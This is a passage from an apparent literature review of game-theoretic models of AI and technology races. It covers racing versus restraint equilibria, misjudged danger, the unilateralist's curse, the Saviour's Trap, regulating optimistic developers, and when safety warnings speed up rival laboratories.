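| | Computing power for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing either force alone eliminates most of the risk, because the two multiply each other. The prize's share of the gap therefore depends on which force Gan removes first. It is 91 per cent if the prize is removed first and 39 per cent if the neglected hazard is, for an average of 65 per cent. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44 per cent.

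These figures cannot show whether danger restrains racers, because in both scenarios Gan assumes that the laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research. He then works out how strongly the chance of winning must depend on speed for them to choose that share. At the 75 per cent risk level, a year's head start has to multiply a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a head start actually matters less than this, danger restrains the laboratories more. Halving the sensitivity of the odds to a head start lowers the risk from 75 to 49 per cent.

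The scenario suggests that one careful laboratory could achieve about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring if it bound all three. If the laboratory cuts its capability research to the level of the rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

In this model, laboratories that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each would take full account of the hazard its research added to. Gan adds that, in practice, publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

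### Whether one actor's restraint lowers the danger

Both results appear in the Careful/Fast game. The benefit of holding back alone disappears as w, the chance that the faster side wins, approaches 1. The table shows how the two thresholds change when enmity is 0.6.

| Chance that the faster side wins (w) | Mutual care is an equilibrium if d is at least | Mutual racing is an equilibrium if d is at most |
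|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22.5% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 30% | 97% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

When w is 1, a competitor facing a racing rival has the same chance of disaster, d, whether or not it races too. That chance therefore cancels out of its choice, just as Tan's expected harm does, and mutual racing is an equilibrium. Mutual care is also an equilibrium once d reaches half the enmity. At a danger of 90 per cent, a competitor gets 0.07 if both race and 0.04 if it alone holds back, so it races if it expects the other to. If both are careful, each gets 0.70, compared with 0.10 for racing alone, so each stays careful if it expects the other to.

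Tan's own numbers have the same structure if the rivals can both decline to deploy. In the row where H is 200, each gets 0 if neither ever deploys, and a rival that deployed alone would expect −10. If both rush to deploy and each is equally likely to deploy first, each expects −25, while one that held back would get −40. Each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. This is true throughout the suicide region, because below the survival threshold a lone deployer expects a loss. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium throughout this region, which widens as the disaster grows.

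*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* presents this as good news. In that post's model, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium once building alone has a negative expected value, however bad it would be to lose the race. This is Tan's survival condition with no deployment cost and no prize for the loser. A 10 per cent chance of disaster is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad.

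Abraham and colleagues also find that danger can make restraint an equilibrium, but Tan argues that they describe the moment before a race begins, when both sides can still choose whether to enter. His own model describes a race under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The payoffs do not establish this assumption about what the rivals expect of each other. It is plausible for two secret programmes but less so if each side can see that the other has stopped. Tan himself concedes, when discussing inspections, that an actor will wait when it knows its rival cannot deploy.

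*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives each state two thresholds for the cost of a catastrophe. Above the first, a state pauses if its rival pauses. Above the second, it pauses even if its rival races. The second threshold can be reached only if pausing alone makes a catastrophe less likely, as it can when a frontrunner pauses and still wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the leader creates danger, enough danger rules out everyone racing.

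The outcome also depends on whether two reckless projects are more dangerous than one. In Polborn's model, a second player at maximum power adds nothing to the risk created by the first. But two AI projects might fail independently. If each has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 75 per cent when both go ahead and 50 per cent when one stops. In a comment, the LessWrong post's author observes that a mutual pause may become the only equilibrium at high levels of danger if a loser's system can also cause the disaster.

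Restraint is harder to achieve in Polborn's model than in Tan's, because even mutual trust is not enough when the contest is sufficiently decisive. Polborn's players can take slightly more risk than their rivals, instead of choosing between full care and none. A tiny increase in power adds only a tiny risk of disaster, but it may be enough to win. In one example, two players value victory at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and their risk rises in proportion to power. If 10 per cent more power gives a player a 57 per cent chance of winning, the safest equilibrium carries a 7 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the same advantage gives a 95 per cent chance of winning, the risk is 42 per cent. In still more decisive contests, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose maximum power.

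The Careful/Fast game avoids this outcome because a rival that breaks away must take on all of the danger at once. An agreement to stop completely may have the same advantage if restarting is a large and risky step, but an agreement merely to be careful lets each side become a little less careful than the other.

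## When actors misjudge the danger or disagree about it

In most of the models so far, the actors know how dangerous the technology is. If they misjudge the danger, they choose how much to invest in safety based on what they believe, but the chance of disaster still depends on the actual danger. The race can therefore be riskier or safer than one between well-informed rivals.

New information about a technology's danger can make actors' beliefs more accurate, make the actors more alarmed, or bring them closer to agreement. When everyone underestimates a very dangerous technology, a convincing report may do all three. But actors who overestimate the danger become less alarmed as their beliefs become more accurate, and a group can agree on an estimate that is badly wrong.

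### Beliefs in the Careful/Fast game

In the Careful/Fast game with enmity of 0.6 and w of 0.8, a rival always races if it estimates the danger to be below 22.5 per cent, always takes care if its estimate is above about 47 per cent, and in between does what it expects the other to do. Because each rival acts on its own estimate, these cutoffs also determine what happens when the estimates differ.

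Suppose the true danger is 60 per cent, and each rival knows what the other believes but isn't persuaded by it.

| First rival's estimate | Second rival's estimate | What they choose | True risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | both Fast | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | both Fast | 60% |
| 60% | 20% | first Careful, second Fast | 48% |
| 40% | 40% | both Careful or both Fast | 0 or 60% |
| 60% | 40% | both Careful | 0 |
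| 60% | 60% | both Careful | 0 |

When both rivals believe the risk is 20 per cent, each expects a payoff of 0.56 from the race, but the true expected payoff is 0.28. Telling both the truth removes the risk. Telling just one reduces it only to 48 per cent, because the other still races and wins 80 per cent of the time. The informed rival's true expected payoff rises to 0.33 and the uninformed rival's to 0.40, so the uninformed rival gains more.

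Making only one rival partly aware of the danger has no effect here. A rival that estimates the risk at 40 per cent will stay careful if its opponent is careful, but will still race against a fast one. The same 20-point correction reduces the risk far more when it reaches the less worried rival. If the first rival already knows the true danger, raising the second's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent cuts the risk from 48 per cent to zero, even though the second still underestimates the danger.

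Agreement between rivals affects the risk separately from the accuracy of their estimates. The estimates of 60 and 20 per cent have the same average, and the same average error, as two estimates of 40 per cent. When the rivals disagree, the risk is 48 per cent. When they agree on 40 per cent, they can avoid disaster entirely, but they can also end up racing at a risk of 60 per cent. If the informed rival adopted the other's estimate of 20 per cent, agreement would make the race more dangerous.

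### A false alarm that keeps both rivals careful

Suppose the true danger is 15 per cent but both rivals believe it is 50 per cent. Both take care, so the risk of disaster is zero and each has an expected payoff of 0.70. If both learn the truth, they race. The risk rises to 15 per cent and each rival's expected payoff falls to 0.595.

Two rivals that overestimate the danger would both be better off if neither learned the truth, but each has a reason to investigate. If only one learns the truth, it can race against a careful opponent, which raises its true expected payoff from 0.70 to 0.76. The opponent still believes the risk is 50 per cent and narrowly prefers to stay careful, so its true payoff falls to 0.47. It would then do better to learn the truth as well. Whether to investigate is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and a false alarm is an unreliable way to keep a race safe.

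Knowing the true danger never leads an actor with no rival to a choice that is worse by its own standards. The public may still lose when the actor learns that taking more risk is in its interest.

### An actor that misjudges how safe its technology is

In Trammell's model of a lone laboratory, from *Notes on risk compensation*, overestimating the amount of safety work can leave the laboratory worse off than deploying nothing risky. A laboratory that knows the true amount of safety work, S, sets its capability at S − k, where k is the value of life without the technology. If S is 2 and k is 1, it chooses a capability of 1 and survives 61 per cent of the time. If it mistakenly believes that S is 4, it chooses a capability of 3. It then thinks its chance of survival is 47 per cent, but the true figure is exp(−3/2), or 22 per cent. Its true expected payoff is 0.89, compared with 1 if it had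 deployed nothing risky.

Overestimating the danger makes a catastrophe less likely. If S is really 4 and the laboratory believes it is 2, the chance of survival is 78 per cent instead of 47. To get this extra safety, the laboratory gives up capability that it would have preferred to have.

Overconfidence does not always strengthen risk compensation, however. Trammell distinguishes between misjudging how safe the technology is and misjudging how much safer it would become with more safety work. The table shows both errors for k = 0, where a laboratory with accurate beliefs exactly offsets every safety improvement. A laboratory's capability then equals the amount of safety work it perceives.

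| True safety work S | Survival if it perceives S | If it perceives 2S | If it perceives S² | If it perceives √S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 14% | 49% |
| 4 | 37% | 14% | 2% | 61% |

Misperception increases risk compensation when a laboratory overestimates the proportional gain from extra safety work, and reduces it when the laboratory underestimates that gain. If S is the real amount of safety work, a laboratory that perceives S² thinks that doubling the work has quadrupled it, so it adds too much capability and the chance of survival falls. One that perceives √S underestimates the improvement, and the capability it adds offsets only part of the benefit. A laboratory that always perceives 2S is in more danger throughout, but it responds to new safety work in the same proportion as an accurate one.

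Trammell therefore recommends safety work whose benefits people are likely to underrate. Secret safety work would be the extreme version, but a laboratory usually has to know about a technique to use it. A reader of the post suggests a more practical response: publicising the gap whenever a safety measure achieves much less than people think. Otherwise the measure may do net harm, because developers take risks that it does not protect against.

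Another reader argues that much technical safety research also helps people reach a shared understanding of the risk. The reader thinks narrowing the range of estimates makes the world much safer, because otherwise the actor that expects the least danger is the one that presses ahead.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of agents, each of whom can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want to serve the common good, but they estimate the action's value separately and with random errors. If each acts whenever its own estimate is positive, the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group, so the group acts too often even if no individual is biased.

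The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Let V be the action's true value and F the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that F(x) is the probability of an error below x. One agent rightly declines a harmful action with probability F(−V). All N agents decline it with probability F(−V) to the power N, so the probability that somebody acts is

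1 − F(−V)^N.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, a single agent acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is about 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. Another example is from the start of the nuclear race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, a mistake that had the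 same effect as underestimating the danger of the weapon.

The curse weakens deterrence, but it doesn't abolish it. With five agents, the formula gives these results:

| True value of the action | Chance that somebody acts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.42 |
| −1 | 58% | 0.58 |
| −2 | 11% | 0.22 |
| −3 | 0.7% | 0.02 |

As an action becomes more harmful, the expected loss rises and then falls, much as disasters do in the model of Stafford and colleagues, because few agents mistake a terrible action for a good one. This depends on the agents' errors staying the same size. If the errors grow in proportion to the stakes, somebody mistakes an action worth −2 for a good one as often as they would one worth −1, and the expected loss doubles.

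Agents who understand the problem can correct for it. An agent's decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably had discouraging evidence. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make an agent when the values of possible actions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. For an action worth −1, the chance that at least one of the four acts falls from 50 to 9 per cent when the threshold rises from 0 to 1.

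*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, shows that following one's own impression is usually not an equilibrium among rational agents. Complete inaction is not an equilibrium either, because if nobody ever acted, their inaction would reveal nothing, and an agent with a favourable impression would have reason to act. In the equilibrium the post derives, agents with favourable impressions act only some of the time.

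In the post's example, 15 people each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each person's impression of it is right 75 per cent of the time. Anyone with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper would then be published 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone followed their own impression. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

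Racers would find it hard to reason this way. A rival may not have deployed because it fears the technology or because its own version isn't ready, and an observer who can't tell which learns little about the danger. Racers also want to win, whereas the agents in the curse have no private interest in acting. Talking may not resolve their disagreement about the danger either. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's current estimates. But Bostrom and colleagues note that real people often start from different beliefs, and that disagreements often survive a thorough briefing.

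One proposal for such cases is that agents defer to the group in how they act, even if they still disagree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year had agreed on guidelines. If any single member can block an action, however, the bias reverses and the most pessimistic member decides. The veto in the United Nations Security Council works this way.

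One objection is that dissidents have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online post, defends unilateral action and says people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse did some good. The objection has less force when the action could cause a permanent disaster, because later successes can't make up for such a loss.

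### Whether the most optimistic racer sets the risk

In Polborn's model of a technology race, only the most powerful version of the technology creates danger, so a player below that level can match it without adding any risk. All players therefore choose the same power in every equilibrium without randomisation. Whether they can hold a given level depends only on the player with the strongest incentive to exceed it.

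Polborn's players agree about the danger but differ in how much they value victory, and the player that values it most is the most reckless. Would a similar result hold if they valued victory equally but disagreed about the danger?

Players still match one another, because each can see that catching up adds no risk, whatever it believes about the danger. For two players, the condition for holding a level of power below the maximum is

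απ/(4 + 2π) ≤ ε,

where α is decisiveness, π is the value of victory relative to the loss from a disaster, and ε is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when power rises by 1 per cent. If beliefs differ, the condition has to hold for each player's own estimate of ε. The player with the lowest estimate is then the one that decides whether the level can last.

In the earlier example, power up to 1 is safe, the maximum is 3, and the true danger at maximum power is 95 per cent. The first player knows this, but the second may not.

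| What the second player believes | Power both choose in the safest equilibrium | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| the truth | 1 | 0 |
| danger is 86% | 1.5 | 53% |
| danger is 63% | 3 | 95% |
| danger is 95%, but power up to 2 is safe | 2 | 78% |

A fairly small mistake by one player raises the lowest achievable risk from zero to 53 per cent. The other player's knowledge makes no difference, since the outcome would be the same if both players made the mistake. In the Careful/Fast game, by contrast, having one informed player does lower the risk.

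In the last row, the second player is reckless in a different sense. It is just as alarmed about unrestricted technology as the first player, but it thinks the danger begins later. Since it sees no harm in the next step, it takes that step, and the first player follows. Polborn's result therefore also applies to beliefs, but the relevant belief is each player's estimate of the danger in going slightly further. A general warning that the technology could be catastrophic may not change that estimate.

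It is hard to tell an actor that thinks the risk is low from one that badly wants to win, because both push ahead. Readers of *Notes on risk compensation* discussed which description fits AI laboratories better. One reader thought that laboratories and outside safety researchers want much the same things and mainly disagree about the risk. Trammell expected their preferences to differ too, for example in how much they care about future generations, but accepted that disagreement about the risk could matter more. The distinction is important because evidence can correct an actor's risk estimate but will not make it care less about winning.

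### The Saviour's Trap

Two rivals can also agree that a technology is dangerous but disagree about whose version is safer. Tan calls the result the Saviour's Trap. An actor that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's wants to deploy first, partly to prevent the disaster it thinks the rival would cause.

The harm from a disaster, H, cancels out in Tan's basic model, but not if an actor believes that its own deployment would cause a disaster with probability d₁ and its rival's with a higher probability d₂. When the winner takes everything, leading is better than following by

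(1 − d₁)V − I + H(d₂ − d₁),

where V is the value of the technology and I the cost of deployment. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium.

Suppose I is 10, and the actor estimates a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it deploys and a 25 per cent chance if its rival does. If it thought both risks were 20 per cent, it would deploy once the technology was worth 12.5, however great the harm. Because it thinks its rival is more dangerous, it deploys sooner as the expected harm from a disaster, H, increases. The threshold falls to 6.25 when H is 100, and to zero when H is 200. When H is 400, the threshold is −12.5, so the actor would deploy even a technology with negative value to keep its rival from going first.

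Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified taking part in the AI race by the need for a safer or better-intentioned leader. Both sides of a race can believe they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong.

Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, so an actor that correctly believes it takes better precautions than its rival can still make the outcome worse by deploying early. If research halves the danger every year, reducing it from 25 to 20 per cent takes about four months. An actor that deploys more than four months early to forestall its rival therefore loses the safety advantage that justified the hurry. Going first does lower the risk if the rival would have deployed at the same moment with weaker precautions.

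Tan presents the trap as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the two work differently. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, and the least worried agent acts. In the Saviour's Trap, the value depends on who acts, and the most worried actor may hurry most. Warnings that raise everyone's estimate of the harm would therefore restrain agents in the curse but speed up those in the trap. Evidence that both sides' precautions are equally weak would remove the saviour premium.

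### Regulating developers who disagree about the danger

A Pigouvian tax charges an actor for the harm it does to others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why such a tax fails to correct for developers' optimism when the regulator can't observe what they believe. The paper's model has one developer, which is more optimistic than the rest of society.

Suppose a regulator thinks a product has a 30 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm to the public, while the developer thinks the chance is 10 per cent. If the developer has to pay for any harm that occurs, it expects to pay 10, whereas the regulator wants it to take account of 30. Charging the developer 300 if the harm occurs would correct this, but the regulator would need to know the developer's estimate to set that charge. A developer that also thought the chance was 30 per cent would expect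 to pay 90, and it might hold back a product that was worth releasing.

Basing the tax on the regulator's own estimate does not solve the problem. The regulator will revise that estimate after a test, and an optimistic developer expects a more favourable revision, and so a lower later tax, than the regulator does.

Tan's proposed liability has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a liability of 400 raised the preemption threshold to 112.5. If the rivals believe the danger is 5 per cent instead of 20, the threshold rises only to about 32, so they deploy a technology worth 50. The effect of the guaranteed forfeit that Tan proposes for uncertified deployment depends much less on beliefs. A forfeit of 80 keeps the threshold at about 95 even when the rivals believe the danger is 5 per cent.

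Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator control the release directly. The regulator decides whether the developer may release the product or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. Because the regulator makes these decisions, the developer's private opinion no longer matters. Financial regulators already use a version of this approach. The United Kingdom introduced a "regulatory sandbox" for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

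Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model in a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as an example of testing before wider deployment. In their model, a lone developer may also choose to test, but its decision does not fully account for the harm to others.

The two-stage policy works only if a test is much less dangerous than a full release and if the developer can withdraw the product afterwards. It would not have helped with the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because the first test could have caused the disaster. It also replaces the developer's judgement with the regulator's, so a mistaken regulator can approve something that a better-informed one would have stopped.

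Choi and colleagues observe that this is close to a model of a monopoly. If there were several developers under one regulator, the same approval rule could restrain them all, including the most optimistic. But regulators in different countries can also disagree about the danger. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

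## When a warning about danger also reveals progress

Actors in a race may be unsure how dangerous the technology is and how far their rivals have got, and one piece of news can change their beliefs about both. If the Americans had warned Germany in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, they would have given German physicists a reason for caution but also revealed that the United States was designing a bomb.

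News of danger makes an actor more afraid of the technology. Learning about progress can make the actor more or less careful, because it changes how the actor judges its chances in the race.

### Learning how far a rival has got

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from the model of Armstrong and colleagues but leave room for luck. A state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, but the state with the higher performance no longer wins for certain. The first state's chance of winning is

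exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent. In the original model m is in effect infinite, so any lead is enough.

Capabilities can be public, private (each state knows only its own) or unknown even to the states themselves. When private capabilities become public, the effect depends on how close the states discover they are. If they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they are close, they cut their safety investment drastically, because a small edge may decide the race.

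Both effects occur even when any lead is enough to win. With enmity of 0.9, a state that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/1.9, while a leader that knows its lead Δ chooses Δ/0.9.

| Capabilities of the two states | Risk if capabilities are private | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 37% | 89% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 68% | 44% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their 2016 model that danger increases as teams know more about capabilities. They noted an exception when enmity is low and capability counts for little compared with risk-taking. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 1, their formulas give a 56 per cent risk if capabilities are private and 42 per cent if they are public.

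Once luck plays a part, the exception covers many more races. Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and both choose safety s. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth enmity × s more than losing. Against that, it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

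s = 2 / (m × enmity),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With enmity of 0.9, the results are as follows:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two equal states | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |
| unlimited | 100% | 0 | 100% |

When capabilities are public, the race to the bottom between well-matched rivals eases quickly as decisiveness falls and luck matters more. When capabilities are private, the risk comes mainly from weak states that cut corners because they assume they are behind. These states become careful more slowly as decisiveness falls, and luck lets them win more often. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues chart, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public information is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and private information is safer above that.

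One part of the 2016 finding holds at every level of decisiveness. A race in which states do not know even their own capabilities is at least as safe as one in which each state knows its own. A state that does not know its own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result or only add risk. Governments usually know more than this about their own programmes, so the case is more useful as a benchmark than as a policy option.

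### Boasts, launches and secrets

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States began rapidly building intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race under private information, in which a state wrongly believed it was behind and took risks it might have avoided had it known the truth.

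The launch of the Sputnik satellite in the same year also sped up the United States, but this time the news was public and proved that the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, now hurried it. A test failed in December, and a satellite reached orbit the following month. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race.

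These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. The missile race was largely about how many missiles each side had, and building more missiles is not the same as taking less care with each one. Still, the cases suggest that the best policy on openness may change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much a given effort would help, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, the race had become more decisive, and openness about progress would have been more dangerous.

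In an online summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager therefore recommend finding out how uncertain progress is before encouraging anyone to reveal capabilities. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs. Openness can also affect whether actors sustain restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, hidden progress makes abandoning restraint more tempting, but faster monitoring can also undermine restraint when trust is neither high nor low.

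In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, news of danger has a more predictable effect on safety than news of progress does. If states come to believe a disaster would do more damage than they had thought, expected safety never falls, whatever they know about capabilities. But what states know is fixed in the model, and the researchers leave the choice of what to disclose for later research.

### A warning with two audiences

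*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models that choice. The paper opens with the AI company Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned from the announcement that they needed to patch their systems, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model good enough to find the flaws. The head of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

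Public records do not show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. Ding has clearer evidence that news of progress can spur a rival. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In the model, a laboratory may find verifiable evidence that its technology is dangerous. It can then publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves that the danger is real but contains no direct information about the laboratory's progress. Defenders respond by taking precautions, and a rival decides whether to accelerate its own research.

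A warning confirms the danger, which gives the rival a reason not to hurry. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the sender is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. Suppose that accelerating is worth 10 to the rival if the sender is advanced and nothing if it is not. From this, the rival subtracts 3 for the drawbacks of hurrying and another 2 for the confirmed danger. It then gains from accelerating only if it thinks the sender is more than 50 per cent likely to be advanced. Without the confirmed danger, the threshold would be 30 per cent.

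Ding calls this threshold u, and uses q for the probability that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced. If q is no higher than u, a warning never causes acceleration. In the example, q is 60 per cent and u is 50 per cent, so a warning sometimes does.

### Why advanced laboratories stay silent

The sender gets a reward b for warning, which includes any payment or publicity as well as the value to the sender of the defenders' precautions. Preparing the warning costs k, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C. If the rival accelerates, an advanced sender loses K_H and any other sender loses a smaller amount, K_L, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.

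Let C = 5, K_H = 2 and K_L = 1, and let x be the chance that the rival accelerates after a warning. A laboratory with a dangerous finding warns if k is below b − 2x when it is advanced, and if k is below b − x otherwise. If x is above zero, advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often than other laboratories with the same evidence of danger.

This silence limits how often the rival accelerates. Suppose b is 1.5. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would publish 30 per cent of their dangerous findings. Then 60 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, no advanced laboratory would warn, so a warning would prove that the sender was not advanced and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates just often enough to be indifferent between accelerating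 and not.

Ding's theorem gives the probability as b/b†, or 1 if that is smaller, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

With these numbers, b† is 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. A reward of 1.5 leads to acceleration after 37.5 per cent of warnings. Raising the reward to 2.5 has the following effects:

| | b = 1.5 | b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | 15% | 25% |
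| Other laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Chance that a sender is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Warnings that lead to acceleration | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Dangerous findings that lead to acceleration | 7% | 19% |

The higher reward persuades more of the advanced laboratories to warn. By itself, this would raise the rival's belief that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory above 50 per cent, so the rival accelerates more often until enough advanced laboratories stop warning again. An official who tracked only the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate and from the same mix of laboratories as before. The official might think the reward had worked, even though the share of dangerous findings that lead to acceleration had nearly tripled.

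The belief stays at exactly 50 per cent only because the rival's cost of accelerating is common knowledge. Ding also considers rivals whose costs differ, for example because some have more spare computing power. Only those with low costs accelerate, so nobody needs to choose at random. A higher reward then raises the belief somewhat, but warnings and acceleration still increase together.

A law requiring every laboratory to publish its dangerous findings would stop laboratories from selectively withholding them. There would then be a 60 per cent chance that a laboratory issuing a warning was advanced, and its rival would accelerate after every warning.

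The severity of the danger to the rival also matters. The next table keeps the reward at 1.5 and varies how much worse the confirmed danger makes hurrying for the rival.

| Added cost of hurrying | Belief needed to accelerate (u) | Dangerous findings that lead to a warning | Warnings that lead to acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 13% | 54% |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 37.5% |
| 2.5 | 55% | 22.5% | 23% |
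| 3 | 60% | 30% | 0 |

Laboratories are more willing to warn about graver dangers because those dangers deter the rival. The warnings that damage safety most are therefore about dangers serious enough to reveal an advanced project but too mild to frighten the rival.

### When news of progress discourages a rival

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If an advanced laboratory's lead were too great to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival instead, and the laboratory would have more reason to warn about the danger.

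In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) studies two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. When a firm reveals its first breakthrough, a rival without one reduces its effort, but a rival that has made one works harder. Firms therefore reveal a breakthrough immediately only when research is slow enough that the rival is probably still behind and will stay there. If research is easy, they never reveal it. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other keeps its own progress secret for the rest of the race.

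Drug companies seem to respond in both ways. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) finds that firms invest less in a field after a strong rival announces an early clinical trial there, and more after a weak rival does. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* finds that the approval of a competitor's drug also makes a firm 13 per cent less likely to report its own trial results. Neither study involves a danger shared by the whole industry, so they support the parts of Ding's model about rivalry but not its conclusions about accidents.

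### When warnings still make accidents less likely

A warning can be worth sending even if it might prompt a rival to accelerate. Suppose the defenders' precautions lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and the rival's acceleration raises it by 6. Warnings then make accidents less likely on average if the rival accelerates after fewer than half of them.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always meet this condition if the laboratory sending the warning gains only a lower chance of an accident that would harm it too. The laboratory pays to prepare the warning and may lose some of its lead. It would do this only if it expected the precautions to outweigh the added danger from its rival, so its decision to warn is evidence that the warning makes an accident less likely.

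An outside reward breaks this link. In the table, the sender would lose 10 in an accident, so a reduction of 3 percentage points in accident risk is worth 0.3 to it, and the rest of b is a subsidy.

| Subsidy | Total reward (b) | Warnings that lead to acceleration | Change in accident risk per warning | Average change per dangerous finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 7.5% | −2.55 points | −0.09 points |
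| 0.7 | 1 | 25% | −1.5 points | −0.18 points |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 37.5% | −0.75 points | −0.14 points |
| 2.2 | 2.5 | 62.5% | +0.75 points | +0.23 points |

Without a subsidy, each warning helps a great deal, but laboratories publish fewer than 4 per cent of their dangerous findings. A subsidy of 0.7 reduces overall risk the most. Larger subsidies lead to more warnings but do more harm through acceleration, and above 1.7 the warnings make accidents more likely than if nobody could warn. If a laboratory already has enough to lose from an accident, any subsidy raises the risk.

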